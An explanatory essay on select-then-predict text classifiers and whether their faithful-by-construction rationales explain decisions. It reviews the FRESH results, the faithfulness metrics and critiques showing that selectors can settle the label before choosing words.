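# Do Faithful-by-Construction Rationales Explain a Model's Decision?

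## How a select-then-predict model works

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, for example "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. Nobody can tell from looking at those numbers why a particular review got its label. A select-then-predict model is a classifier that gives a reason along with the label. It has two networks, and the first passes only a few words of the text to the second.

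Take this review:

> Slow at first but the acting is superb and the ending moving.

The first network, the selector, receives all twelve words and picks three of them, "acting is superb". The second network, the predictor, receives only those three words and outputs "positive". The user gets the label and the three words. Researchers call these words the rationale or the highlight.

The predictor labelled the review positive based only on the rationale, which says that the acting is superb. But the selector's input was the whole review, including "slow at first", which it dropped. Researchers disagree about whether the rationale explains the whole model's decision or only the last step of it.

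Some notation makes the set-up exact. Let x be the input text. The selector s turns x into a mask h = s(x), a list with a one for every word to keep and a zero for every other word. For the review above, h = (0,0,0,0,0,1,1,1,0,0,0,0). Read the symbol ⊙ as "keep only the selected words", so that h ⊙ x is the rationale. The predictor p turns the rationale into a label, and the output of the whole model is

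f(x) = p(h ⊙ x), with h = s(x).

The formula guarantees that changing "ending" to "soundtrack" cannot change the output if the mask stays the same, because p receives exactly the same words as before. The guarantee doesn't cover cases where the mask changes too. The text x enters the formula twice, once as the words that p receives and once as the input to s. For this reason, critics such as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that the selector may already have made the decision.

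### Training from labels alone

The design goes back to *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), which called the selector a "generator" and the predictor an "encoder". Its main test used beer reviews from a website where users also rate each beer's appearance, smell and palate with stars. The model had to learn from the texts and ratings alone, without examples of which words were good reasons, because such examples aren't available in most practical applications.

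Lei and colleagues required two things of a rationale: it must be short, and it must suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. They simply assumed that a person can interpret a short selection. During training, the two networks together try to lower a single cost:

cost = (p(h ⊙ x) − y)² + λ₁ × (selected words) + λ₂ × (switches)

Here y is the correct rating, and a switch is any place where a selected word is next to an unselected one. The researcher chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂. The first term falls as the predictor's output gets closer to y, the second penalises long rationales, and the third penalises scattered ones.

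The film review shows how the penalties trade off when λ₂ is twice λ₁, as in the beer experiments on rationales. Selecting "acting is superb" gives a penalty of 7λ₁, for three words and two switches. Selecting just "superb" and "moving" raises the penalty to 8λ₁, despite being one word shorter, because the two separate words make three switches. Keeping the whole review gives 12λ₁. Without a penalty on length, nothing would rule that out, since the full text is always a trivially sufficient rationale for itself, as Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. Later models mostly keep both penalties, but many replace the count of selected words with the distance from a target share of the text, according to Hu and Yu (2024) in *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability*.

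The training loss rewards the selector for choosing words from which this particular predictor gets the answer right, and no term rewards it for finding the words a person would call the reason. While both networks are still learning, the selector therefore needs the predictor's guidance to find important words, and the predictor needs the selector's output to learn the task. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) describes this as a "chicken and egg" problem.

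Choosing whole words makes the selector harder to train. Each word is either in or out, so a slight adjustment to the selector usually leaves the rationale unchanged and gives ordinary gradient training no useful gradient. Lei and colleagues instead minimised the average loss over all possible selections. Their reviews average 145 words, and a text of that length has more than 10⁴³ possible selections. A computer can sample only a few of them, so its estimate of the average is noisy.

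Human annotators had marked which sentences discuss which aspect of the beer in about 1,000 reviews. When the model predicted the appearance rating, 96% of the words it selected were in sentences about appearance. The figures were 95% for smell and 80% for palate, and the rationales took up between 7% and 14% of the text. A baseline that selected words by attention, the weights a network places on different positions in its input, reached 81%, 88% and 65% on the same three aspects. In a separate run that predicted all the ratings together, the model had an error close to that of a network with access to the full text.

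Beers rated well on one aspect tend to be rated well on the others, so a model could learn to predict the smell rating from remarks about taste. To reduce this problem, Lei and colleagues trained on subsets of reviews whose ratings were less correlated. Even so, the percentages only measure whether the selected words lie where a person would look for them. The paper relies on the architecture to establish that the model's decision came from those words.

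### What makes an explanation faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithful explanations from plausible ones, a distinction that most of the later debate uses. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing.

A plausible explanation may not be faithful, and vice versa. Suppose an ordinary classifier, which works from the full text, labelled the film review positive because of the word "moving". An explanation that highlights "superb" would be plausible but unfaithful. If the classifier had instead relied on the word "at", which happened to be linked with good reviews in its training data, an explanation that highlights "at" would be faithful but implausible.

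Plausible but unfaithful explanations are the most worrying. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. Studying the explanation more closely would not help the judge, because anyone who could tell by inspection whether it matches the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

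Highlights that help users aren't necessarily faithful either. The same paper describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decides.

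For select-then-predict models, researchers usually apply a narrower standard, under which a rationale is faithful if it was provably the predictor's only input. By that standard, "acting is superb" is faithful regardless of how the selector chose it. Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) call such a model "faithful by construction" in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*.

For other models researchers need some way to measure faithfulness, and two scores have become common. Both appear in DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of texts with human-marked rationales. Let m(x) be the probability that a classifier m gives to the label it predicts for x. Then

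sufficiency = m(x) − m(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(text without the rationale)

Sufficiency measures whether the rationale alone supports the same prediction. A low score is good because it means the model loses little confidence when the rest of the text is removed. Comprehensiveness measures whether the rationale includes everything relevant to the prediction. A high score is good because the model should lose confidence when the rationale is removed.

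Suppose a full-text classifier gives the film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. It gives 0.88 from "acting is superb" alone, so sufficiency is 0.02, which is very good. It still gives 0.70 from the leftover words, "slow at first but the and the ending moving". Comprehensiveness is only 0.20 because those words include "moving", which is also praise.

A different rationale, "slow", "superb" and "moving", gives 0.80 alone, since "slow" lowers the probability, and the leftover words give 0.50. Its sufficiency is worse than the first rationale's, at 0.10, but its comprehensiveness is better, at 0.40, so the two scores disagree about which rationale is more faithful. These numbers are made up, but Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two scores, and a third common one, can rank the same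 pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the choice of test partly determines which explanation is judged more faithful, and that this choice needs its own justification.

Yu and colleagues define "sufficient" and "comprehensive" slightly differently from the benchmark. They call a rationale sufficient if it predicts the correct label as well as the full text does, and comprehensive if the leftover words predict that label clearly worse. These conditions concern the text and its true label, whereas the benchmark's scores describe how one classifier responds.

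### Explanations computed after the fact

The usual alternative to a select-then-predict model is to take an unmodified full-text classifier and explain its label afterward. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if each word's numerical representation changed slightly. LIME runs the classifier on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results. Other methods use the classifier's attention weights. These methods all score every word, and the top-scoring words serve as the explanation.

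Nothing guarantees that the scores reflect how the classifier made its decision. Attention is the clearest example. When a modern network places a weight on the position of "superb", its representation of that position may already contain information from "slow", "ending" and every other word in the review. Jain and colleagues argue that the weight then reflects an unknown interaction between all the words, so it is misleading to attribute it to "superb" alone.

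The *ERASER* results on real film reviews illustrate the problem. DeYoung and colleagues applied attention, gradients and LIME to the same classifier. Attention agreed best with the words that people had marked, scoring 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed by gradients at 0.39 and LIME at 0.28. On comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness, the order was reversed, with LIME best at 0.19, gradients at 0.14 and attention worst at 0.13.

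In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two classifiers on nonsense, such as random strings of full stops and commas with random labels. There was nothing to learn, and the classifiers performed at chance level. Over many such strings, an unbiased explanation method should pick every position about equally often as the most important one, but the six methods they tried did not. The simplest gradient method usually had the strongest preference for particular positions, and in one case it strongly favoured the start of the text. Some of this bias could come from the classifiers, but the methods also differed from one another on the same classifier, so at least some of them must add their own.

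Researchers still use sufficiency and comprehensiveness to judge such explanations, for example in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026). But nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every score is an indirect measure that rests on assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness "an open validation problem". In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) also mention that after-the-fact methods require heavy computation and produce explanations that are hard to interpret.

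A select-then-predict model is appealing because it removes the need to test which words the predictor used. The predictor receives only the few words selected for it. DeYoung and colleagues regarded the models of this type in their benchmark as "inherently faithful", so they reported no faithfulness scores for them and checked only how well the rationales matched the human ones.

Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this kind of reasoning. They argued that a model's inherent interpretability is a claim that needs to be checked, and that its explanations should face the same tests as those computed after the fact. They gave the example of attention, which some researchers had treated as inherently interpretable until a series of papers in 2019 cast doubt on it.

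## The case for treating the selected text as the explanation

Supporters of select-then-predict models base their case on a property that anyone can check by reading the program, without running any experiments.

### What the design guarantees

The guarantee is that no unselected word reaches the predictor. In symbols, for any two texts x and x′,

if s(x) ⊙ x = s(x′) ⊙ x′, then f(x) = f(x′).

Two texts with the same rationale always get the same label. Another review might read, "The plot drags but the acting is superb and nothing else works." If the selector picks "acting is superb" here too, the model has to label this review positive, like the first one, despite the complaints.

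The formula holds for any predictor p. Jain and colleagues stress that p can be "arbitrarily complex". Nobody needs to understand how a huge network works to know that it can't use a word it never received.

The guarantee depends on removing the unselected words before the network mixes information from different positions. The predictors in *Learn from A Rationalist* therefore start by replacing the numbers that represent those words with zeros.

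Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call this property "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. It establishes that the predictor did not use "ending", but the predictor may also have ignored "is", which was selected. The guarantee applies only to the predictor's step, since the selector did read "ending". Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, still describe certification of exclusion as the design's "unique advantage".

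### Why attention weights don't exclude anything

A word with a low attention weight can still have a large effect on the prediction, as Yu and colleagues point out. This is partly because the model mixes information between positions. Attention weights therefore differ from selecting text, although they can look like a softer version of it, with a number for every word and many close to zero.

The weights also aren't unique. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, studied BERT, a widely used language network. Each of its attention units multiplies one vector per word by that word's weight and adds the results. Suppose the vector for "the" lies halfway between the vectors for "superb" and "moving". Lowering the weight on "the" from 0.3 to 0.1 and raising the other two by 0.1 each gives the same sum. The prediction stays the same, but a highlight based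 on the weights would look different. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a text is longer than the number of dimensions in a unit's vectors, which is 64 in the version of BERT they used, infinitely many sets of weights can generally give the same output.

Newer models have the same problem. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) gives examples from the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B in which the first token of a text (a token is a word or part of one) receives a lot of attention but adds very little to the result. How much a token adds also depends on the size of its vector and on whether that vector points the same way as the total. The paper also tested four language models by removing tokens to find out which ones mattered. Raw attention weights were the worst guide of the four importance measures it compared.

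Training does little to push a model's weights to zero. Yu and colleagues consider a text of two sentences, one more informative than the other. A predictor that uses soft weights usually does best when both sentences get some weight, because it has more information. In their illustration, loss is lowest when the less informative sentence has the larger weight.

### FRESH: selecting and predicting with separately trained networks

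Jain and colleagues proposed a simpler procedure, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), which trains the parts one after the other to avoid the difficulties of joint training.

FRESH starts with an ordinary full-text classifier, either BERT or a close relative. After the classifier is trained, FRESH discards its labels and uses it only to score the words of each text. One version takes the scores from attention, averaging the weights in the second-to-last layer at the position BERT uses for classification. Another uses gradients.

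Next, a simple rule turns the scores into a rationale. Suppose the words of the film review get these made-up scores:

| Slow | at | first | but | the | acting | is | superb | and | the | ending | moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .10 | .02 | .03 | .05 | .02 | .09 | .06 | .25 | .04 | .02 | .09 | .23 |

With a limit of three words, the "top-k" rule keeps the three highest-scoring words, "Slow", "superb" and "moving". The "contiguous" rule keeps the three-word stretch with the highest total, which is "acting is superb" at .40. Both rules use the same scores, but only the top-k rationale contains any criticism.

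Finally, FRESH trains a second classifier, the predictor, on the cut-down texts and their original labels. When a new text comes in, the first network scores it, the rule cuts it down and the predictor labels what remains. Jain and colleagues also tried training another network to imitate the cuts, but this didn't improve the results.

On this argument, attention weights can produce a faithful explanation despite their flaws, because the scores themselves don't need to be faithful. They only determine which words the predictor receives, and aren't meant to explain how the first classifier reached its own label. If "superb" scores highly for some irrelevant reason, the predictor still has only the selected words to work from. The rationale is then, in the paper's phrase, "faithful with respect to" the predictor.

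By this logic, a rule that picked words at random would produce equally faithful rationales. Bad scores make the predictor less accurate, but they don't weaken the guarantee. Supporters therefore judge a selector mainly by the predictor's accuracy at a given rationale length. *Learn from A Rationalist* argues that this measure is more objective than agreement with human highlights, because training data can contain real patterns that no person would mark.

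### How much accuracy the guarantee costs

Jain and colleagues tested FRESH on five datasets. The table below gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, averaged over the classes. The FRESH scores are for the best of four versions (attention or gradients, top-k or contiguous). The last column gives the better of two versions of Lei and colleagues' joint training, which Jain and colleagues rebuilt with BERT to make the comparison fair.

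| Task | Average length in words | Share kept | Full text | FRESH | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST) | 17 | 20% | .90 | .81 | .74 |
| Topic of news articles (AGNews) | 30 | 20% | .94 | .91 | .92 |
| Results of medical trials (Evidence Inference) | 349 | 10% | .73 | .68 | .53 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (Movies) | 728 | 30% | .95 | .94 | .87 |
| True or false answers about a passage (MultiRC) | 297 | 20% | .68 | .67 | .64 |

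The loss was largest on SST, where 20% of a sentence is only three or four words. On Movies the loss was .01, but the rationale was over 200 words, which is long for an explanation. For the medical trials and MultiRC, the predictor also received the full question, so the selection and the guarantee applied only to the accompanying text.

Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of scores. On SST, FRESH reached .81 with attention scores but only .68 and .70 with gradient scores. FRESH was also more consistent than joint training on SST. Over five training runs that differed only in their random starting point, Jain and colleagues got between .80 and .82 using FRESH with attention scores, while joint training with scattered words ranged from .47 to .84. The best joint run therefore beat every FRESH run, but joint training did not reliably score that high.

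These results are from 2020, and the gap has since almost closed on some tasks. On IMDB film reviews, *Learn from A Rationalist* reports an accuracy of .912 from about 10% of the tokens, compared with .914 from the full text. Accuracy fell much more on CIFAR 100, a set of small photographs sorted here into 20 categories, where keeping 15% of each image lowered it from .947 to .830.

### Whether people can use the selected words

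A rationale could be faithful and accurate but still mean nothing to a reader. To check this, Jain and colleagues had paid online workers do the predictor's task, showing them only the rationales for 100 texts each from Movies and MultiRC. Three workers labelled each rationale, and the majority answer counted. The study also included passages that human annotators had marked and passages selected at random.

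| Source of the rationale | Movies, contiguous | Movies, scattered words | MultiRC, contiguous | MultiRC, scattered words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .84 | .65 | .65 | .58 |
| Joint training | .88 | .84 | .57 | .66 |
| FRESH | .92 | .87 | .69 | .65 |

With the human-marked passages, the workers got .99 right on Movies and .87 on MultiRC.

FRESH's .92 on Movies is less impressive next to the random baseline. A random stretch covering 30% of a film review usually makes the verdict clear, and FRESH's selections helped with only eight more reviews out of 100. The scattered words are better evidence, because FRESH's scored .87 and random ones scored .65. On MultiRC, FRESH's contiguous passages beat random ones by only four texts, and the workers were slightly less confident with FRESH's passages (2.78 against 2.85 on a four-point scale). So the selected words carry meaning for people, clearly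 on film reviews but only marginally on MultiRC. The experiment measures how useful the words are to a human reader, so it can't show that the predictor uses them the same way.

### What a guaranteed rationale is good for

Jacovi and Goldberg list three uses for highlights, which they call dispute, debug and advice.

Someone disputing a decision, for example in a legal setting, can object that the model ignored something important, such as "slow at first", or that the words it did use don't justify the result. The first objection is stronger here because the predictor certainly never received the excluded words. The operator of an attention-based model could always answer that the low-weight words may have counted after all. The same reasoning applies to sensitive information. Jain and colleagues point out that without faithful explanations nobody can know whether a model exploits features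 such as gender. If no selected word reveals a person's gender, the predictor can't have used it, although the selector might have.

A developer can use the rationale to tell whether an error came from the selector or the predictor, which need different repairs. Suppose the model wrongly labels the first film review negative. If the rationale is "slow at first", the selector chose the wrong text. If it is "acting is superb", the predictor misclassified the right text.

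A rationale can also show that a correct answer rests on the wrong evidence. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, built a model that checks claims against Wikipedia articles. It judges the claim separately against each sentence, adopts the most confident answer and presents that sentence as the rationale. Its F1 score was 90.1 out of 100, compared with 90.2 for a BERT model given the whole article. But it gave the right label and found the complete evidence that annotators had marked in only 72% of cases. In about 18% of cases the label was right but the evidence was not, which label accuracy alone would not show. The approach worked badly on film reviews, where a single text often contains evidence for both labels.

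The third use, advice, is for people who don't know the right answer and have to decide how far to trust the model. *Learn from A Rationalist* gives the example of a model that predicts cancer from a radiology report and selects the name of the hospital as its rationale. A doctor would consider this a terrible reason, but it is still valuable as an explanation because it accurately reflects a bias in the training data, and the doctor can see from it not to rely on the prediction.

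Some of the newest systems of this kind are also meant for use in medicine. *Tree-of-Evidence* (Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues, 2026) divides hospital records into units, such as an hour of vital signs or a few sentences of a radiology report. It separates the selector from the predictor so that the model cannot use evidence it didn't select. With as few as five units, the system kept over 98% of the full model's score for ranking positive cases above negative ones. However, results from chest X-rays and heart recordings go to the predictor without any selection, so a doctor who saw only the five units would not see everything the prediction was based on. The system also searches for units that reproduce the decision it has already computed from the full record.

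### What its designers concede

Supporters make claims of different strengths. Brinner and Zarrieß write that restricting a classifier to the rationale ensures that the selected words "were responsible for the classification". This goes further than the guarantee, which doesn't establish that every selected word mattered. Glockner and colleagues acknowledge that the sentence their own model selects may contain information that wasn't necessary for its prediction.

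Jain and colleagues are more cautious, conceding that FRESH "cannot readily say why this specific rationale was selected in the first place" and that they don't clearly understand how the predictor uses it. For the film review, the guarantee doesn't explain why "acting is superb" was selected and "the ending moving" was not. In FRESH, that depends on the first classifier, which is an ordinary full-text network and as opaque as any other. The guarantee also doesn't show whether the predictor responded to "superb" alone or to the whole phrase. It supports a more modest claim, that the rationale is faithful with respect to the predictor, because the predictor received no other text from the review.

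## The case that the selector makes the decision

The selector reads the whole review before the predictor receives anything, and the guarantee doesn't limit how the selector uses that information. Critics base their case on this gap.

### How an unselected word can change the output

In the film review with the rationale "acting is superb", the predictor never received the last word, "moving". Changing that word to "dreadful" could still flip the label, because the selector reads the whole review. It may now pick "the ending dreadful", and the predictor would then receive only those three words and output "negative".

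The algebra shows where the effect comes from. Let x′ be the text x with one unselected word changed, and let p output the probability of "positive". Adding and subtracting p(s(x) ⊙ x′), the output for the new text under the old mask, gives

f(x′) − f(x) = [p(s(x) ⊙ x′) − p(s(x) ⊙ x)] + [p(s(x′) ⊙ x′) − p(s(x) ⊙ x′)]

The first bracket is the effect of the change with the mask held fixed, which is always zero because x and x′ have the same selected words. The second bracket is the effect of the new mask, and nothing in the architecture makes it zero. The predictor therefore uses only the selected words, but the whole model's output can also depend on the other words through the mask.

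| Claim about the rationale "acting is superb" | Does the guarantee establish it? |
|---|---|
| The predictor did not receive "moving" | Yes |
| While the selection stays the same, changing "moving" cannot change the label | Yes |
| Changing "moving" cannot change the label | No |
| The model as a whole made no use of "moving" | No |

This dependence on unselected words isn't a defect in itself, since anyone looking for the most telling phrase in a review has to read the whole review. In this example, the new word also appears in the new rationale, so a user who compared the two rationales could work out what happened. The dependence is more troubling if a word can change the label without ever appearing in a rationale.

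The selector also has a lot of power over the decision whenever a text has evidence on both sides. The predictor would probably output "negative" given only "slow at first", and it outputs "positive" given only "acting is superb". A selector that passes on only the praise has therefore mostly made the decision, which it would have left to the predictor by passing on both phrases.

### A selector that passes on a verdict

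Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe a model in which the selector makes the whole decision. An ordinary full-text classifier first labels the review. The selector then keeps the first word if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative. They then train a predictor to reproduce the classifier's label from the selected words, which it can do just by counting them.

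Here is what this model would do with two reviews:

| Review | Full-text label | Rationale | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow at first but the acting is superb and the ending moving. | positive | Slow | positive |
| Superb acting but the plot drags and the ending is a mess. | negative | Superb acting | negative |

The model is as accurate as the full-text classifier. The guarantee also holds, because the predictor never receives "the plot drags". Yet the rationales do not explain why the first review counts as positive and the second as negative. Those reasons are inside the full-text classifier, and adding a selector does not make it any less opaque.

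Training that minimises prediction error plus the usual penalties on rationales would favour the word-counting model, if it found that model. With the weights from the earlier example, where each switch is penalised as much as two words, "acting is superb" had a penalty of 7λ₁. "Slow" has a penalty of 3λ₁, for one word and one switch, and "Superb acting" has 4λ₁.

Zheng and colleagues point out that requiring comprehensive rationales doesn't help either. The selector can give the predictor every relevant phrase in the review and still include the one or two opening words as a signal. The predictor can then ignore everything except the signal. The longer rationale makes the problem harder to spot because it looks much more reasonable.

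A user would soon suspect a model that explains a positive label with "Slow", so Zheng and colleagues also describe a disguised version. Its selector keeps the three most positive words if the full-text label is positive and the three most negative if the label is negative. It finds these words by comparing each word's numerical representation with those of words on a prepared list.

Suppose a review reads, "The leads are charming and funny and the score is lovely, but the plot is dull, predictable and endless." If the full-text classifier labels it negative, the rationale is "dull", "predictable", "endless". If the label is positive, the rationale is "charming", "funny", "lovely". Either one would satisfy most readers. But the hard part of classifying this review is weighing three compliments against three complaints, and that happened before the selection. The rationale would look the same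 if the classifier had based its label on the director's name.

So far the full-text classifier is a separate component, which an engineer could find by reading the program. Zheng and colleagues propose removing it in the last step of the construction by distillation, which means training one network to copy the behaviour of another system. The new selector learns from many texts, each paired with the mask that the two-part system chose, until it produces the same masks by itself. The resulting model has one selector and one predictor, the same architecture as any other select-then-predict model.

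This model is a counterexample to the claim that the architecture alone makes a model interpretable, because it has that architecture and isn't interpretable. Zheng and colleagues add that a flexible selector could learn the same behaviour without anyone designing it, and then in effect control what the predictor learns.

### Deciding on "Iran" and passing on "disappointed"

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a related failure that needs no signal such as a word count. They call it the dominant selector. Their example is an invented film review:

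> Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short.

The model wrongly labels this review negative and gives "disappointed" as its rationale. In the training data, however, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases like "not disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" makes the label positive. The selector responded to "Iran" but passed "disappointed" to the predictor, so the word that changed the label appears in neither the rationale nor the predictor's input.

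In the example, training rewards the selector for imitating rationales marked by people, who avoid giving "Iran" as a reason because it would look prejudiced. Training therefore rewards the selector for using "Iran" to predict the label while never selecting it. This incentive depends on the human examples, since training on labels alone would not discourage selecting "Iran", although it would not particularly encourage it either.

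The predictor follows the selector's decision because it learns from selected words rather than whole reviews. Suppose 1,000 training reviews contain "disappointed" and 600 of them are negative, so the word alone is weak evidence. The selector passes the word on in only 500 of these reviews, mostly ones that other words already mark as negative, and 450 of the 500 are negative. The predictor therefore learns that "disappointed" means a 90% chance of a negative review instead of 60%, and the extra confidence comes from words it never receives.

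*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same effect can make a pattern related to the label in the selected texts even if it is unrelated to the label in the original ones. In symbols, P(label | pattern) = P(label) doesn't imply P(label | pattern, selector) = P(label). In one example, which they admit they cherry-picked, a trained model correctly predicted a positive rating for a beer's appearance with a single full stop from the review as the rationale. A reader can tell that something is wrong when the rationale is a full stop, but could easily miss the problem when it is "disappointed", which looks like a good reason.

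Jacovi and Goldberg call the hidden sequence "predict-select-predict", as opposed to the advertised "select-predict". They show how it affects someone who wants to dispute a decision, using two imaginary models that both label a long, mixed review of a plastic book holder positive. The first selects only the word "nice", and the second selects enough phrases to summarise the review. A customer then claims that the product's sturdiness played no part in the decision. Nobody can check this with the first model, because the selector may have relied on the remarks about sturdiness before choosing "nice". The second model has the same architecture, so its selector may also have decided before it selected anything, although the claim seems easier to check with this model.

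### A model that selects "very" from "very good"

Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, ran into the same problem while looking for models on which to test after-the-fact explanation methods. The tests needed models whose important words were already known. Select-then-predict models may not be suitable, because the words they select, which should be the important ones, may not faithfully explain their predictions.

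The thesis illustrates this with a small model that works by four rules, tried in order:

| If the text contains | The selector passes on | The predictor outputs |
|---|---|---|
| "very good" | "very" | 1 |
| "not good" | "not" | −0.8 |
| "good" | "good" | 0.8 |
| none of these | nothing | 0 |

For "The movie is very good", the rationale is "very" and the score is 1. Changing "good" to "long" leaves nothing to select, and the score drops to 0. So the score depends on "good", even though "good" isn't in the rationale. For "The movie is good", the same model correctly selects "good". A user who tried only a few sentences of that kind would find nothing wrong.

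Camburu proposes a simple check, which is to run the whole model again on the rationale alone and see whether the output stays the same:

f(rationale) = f(x)

Given only "very", the model finds none of its phrases and outputs 0 instead of 1, so this rationale fails. Given only "good", it outputs 0.8 again, so that rationale passes. In practice, Camburu used a stricter condition, requiring the selector to select the whole rationale again when given only that rationale. The predictor then gets the same words as before, so its output must be the same.

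The check catches this model but wouldn't catch the disguised model of Zheng and colleagues. Given only "dull", "predictable" and "endless", the full-text classifier would surely output "negative", and the selector would pick the same three words. The rationale passes even the stricter test, although the original decision may have depended on something else. "Disappointed" could also pass, since it is weakly negative by itself.

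Rationales can also include words that the model didn't need. Suppose a model has learned that the word "bottle" means a positive review. If its rationale includes "bottle" along with some real praise, readers will naturally assume that the model relied on the praise. Finding out which selected words matter takes more than one extra run of the model, because any subset of them might be enough for the prediction. Ten selected words have 1,024 subsets, and Camburu leaves open whether there is a quicker way to check them.

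### What is left to interpret

Supporters accept that the predictor can be a black box. Zheng and colleagues ask "exactly what about the model is interpretable" if nobody understands the selector either. They argue that accepting a rationale without knowing why the selector chose it is not really different from accepting an ordinary classifier's label.

That goes a little too far. We know that the predictor in a select-then-predict model worked without "slow at first", and we can't say that about any stage of an ordinary classifier. But this is a fact about only one connection between two opaque networks, which is much less than most people would expect from an interpretable model.

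Zheng and colleagues also compare the rationale with an embedding, the list of numbers that a network computes from its input just before the final step. An image classifier turns a photograph into an embedding and predicts the label from that embedding alone. The embedding condenses the input, and similar pictures tend to have similar embeddings. Still, researchers rarely treat an embedding as the explanation of a label, because the network that produced it is a black box. By this argument, a rationale shouldn't count as an explanation just because it consists of words.

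The comparison shows that passing everything through a narrow intermediate step isn't enough to explain a decision. But people can read a rationale. They can check whether "acting is superb" supports "positive", and in Jain and colleagues' experiments they could often work out the right label from the selected words. Nobody can do this with a list of several hundred numbers. Reading the rationale only helps, though, if the predictor uses the words for their meaning. In the word-counting model, being able to read "Superb acting" makes matters worse, because it suggests the opposite of the label.

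Another argument starts from Zheng and colleagues' view that an explanation should help people understand how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. To understand this, people need to know how the text leads to the rationale as well as how the rationale leads to the label. Someone who knows only that "acting is superb" leads to "positive" can't predict the label of a new review containing those words, because the selector might choose other words.

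They would like the selector to be an "unbiased evidence collector" that marks the relevant evidence for every label and leaves the weighing to the predictor. For the film review, it would pass on "slow" as well as "superb" and "moving". This division of labour is sensible, but the architecture doesn't enforce it, and confirming that a particular selector works this way requires understanding the selector.

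### Every explanation stops somewhere

A defender of rationales can object that this asks too much. A short circuit can explain a house fire even if nobody knows what caused the short circuit. If every explanation needed an explanation of its own, nobody could explain anything. So perhaps "acting is superb" explains the label, and why the selector chose those words is a separate question.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a rationale is worthless until the selector is fully understood, but it is a weaker defence of the claim that the rationale is the reason for the decision. When a court clerk reads a verdict from a slip of paper, the slip explains why the clerk said "guilty", but not why the jury convicted. The rationale in the word-counting model is like the slip, because it causes the final output, but everything a person would want to know about happened earlier.

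An explanation can therefore reasonably stop at the rationale if the selector gathered evidence and the predictor weighed it, but not if the selector had already settled the label. To make this point, the critics don't need a complete account of the selector. They need only enough to tell these two cases apart, which can't be done from the architecture because it is the same in both.

### How much supporters promised

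Another defence is that Jain and colleagues made only the modest claim about the predictor, which the constructions above do not contradict.

Yu and colleagues go further and describe a "certification of exclusion", meaning that unselected words contribute nothing to the prediction. Liu and colleagues repeat this claim in the same paper as the full-stop rationale. The claim is correct if "prediction" means the predictor's step for a given selection, but the "dreadful" example refutes it if "prediction" means the label that the model gives to a text. Most users deal only with the text and the label, so they are likely to understand it in the second sense.

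Some of the advertised benefits, such as being able to tell whether a model exploits a person's gender, also need the stronger claim. Suppose a model screens job applications, and its selector picks "led a team of twelve" from men's applications and "took a year off" from those of women with otherwise identical careers. No selected word mentions gender, and the predictor treats the same words in the same way for everyone, but the model as a whole still discriminates. The modest claim remains true in this case, but it wouldn't help an applicant detect the discrimination.

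### From possible to actual

Zheng and colleagues built their model by hand, and Jacovi and Goldberg invented their example review. These constructions prove that a select-then-predict model can hide its decision in the selector, but not that any model in use does so. Training might never produce such a model.

There is some evidence that training can lead a selector to signal the answer through what it selects. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) studies models that select measurements from a table instead of words. In one of its examples, a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. Temperature decides the outcome every day, so a good explanation should always include it. But the model scores better on its training objective if it selects temperature only on cold days. On warm days the selector leaves the entry blank, and the predictor learns that a blank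 means warm. The predictions are just as accurate, and the penalty for selected features is lower, by half if half the days are warm.

Ellinson and colleagues proved that the usual training objective favours such omissions whenever what matters about a feature is which range it falls in, not its exact value. The proof shows that the better-scoring solution exists, but they note that training could get stuck before reaching it.

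The researchers therefore tested this on artificial data. Each example had eleven random numbers, and the sign of the eleventh determined which formula produced the label, so the eleventh number was always important. According to the theory, a model could leave it out half the time without losing accuracy. INVASE, an earlier method that trains selector and predictor together, selected it only about 51% of the time. L2X, another such method, selected it about 58% of the time. When the researchers added the missing eleventh number back into INVASE's selections by hand, the selections contained over 99% of the important features, so this omission accounted for nearly all of INVASE's misses.

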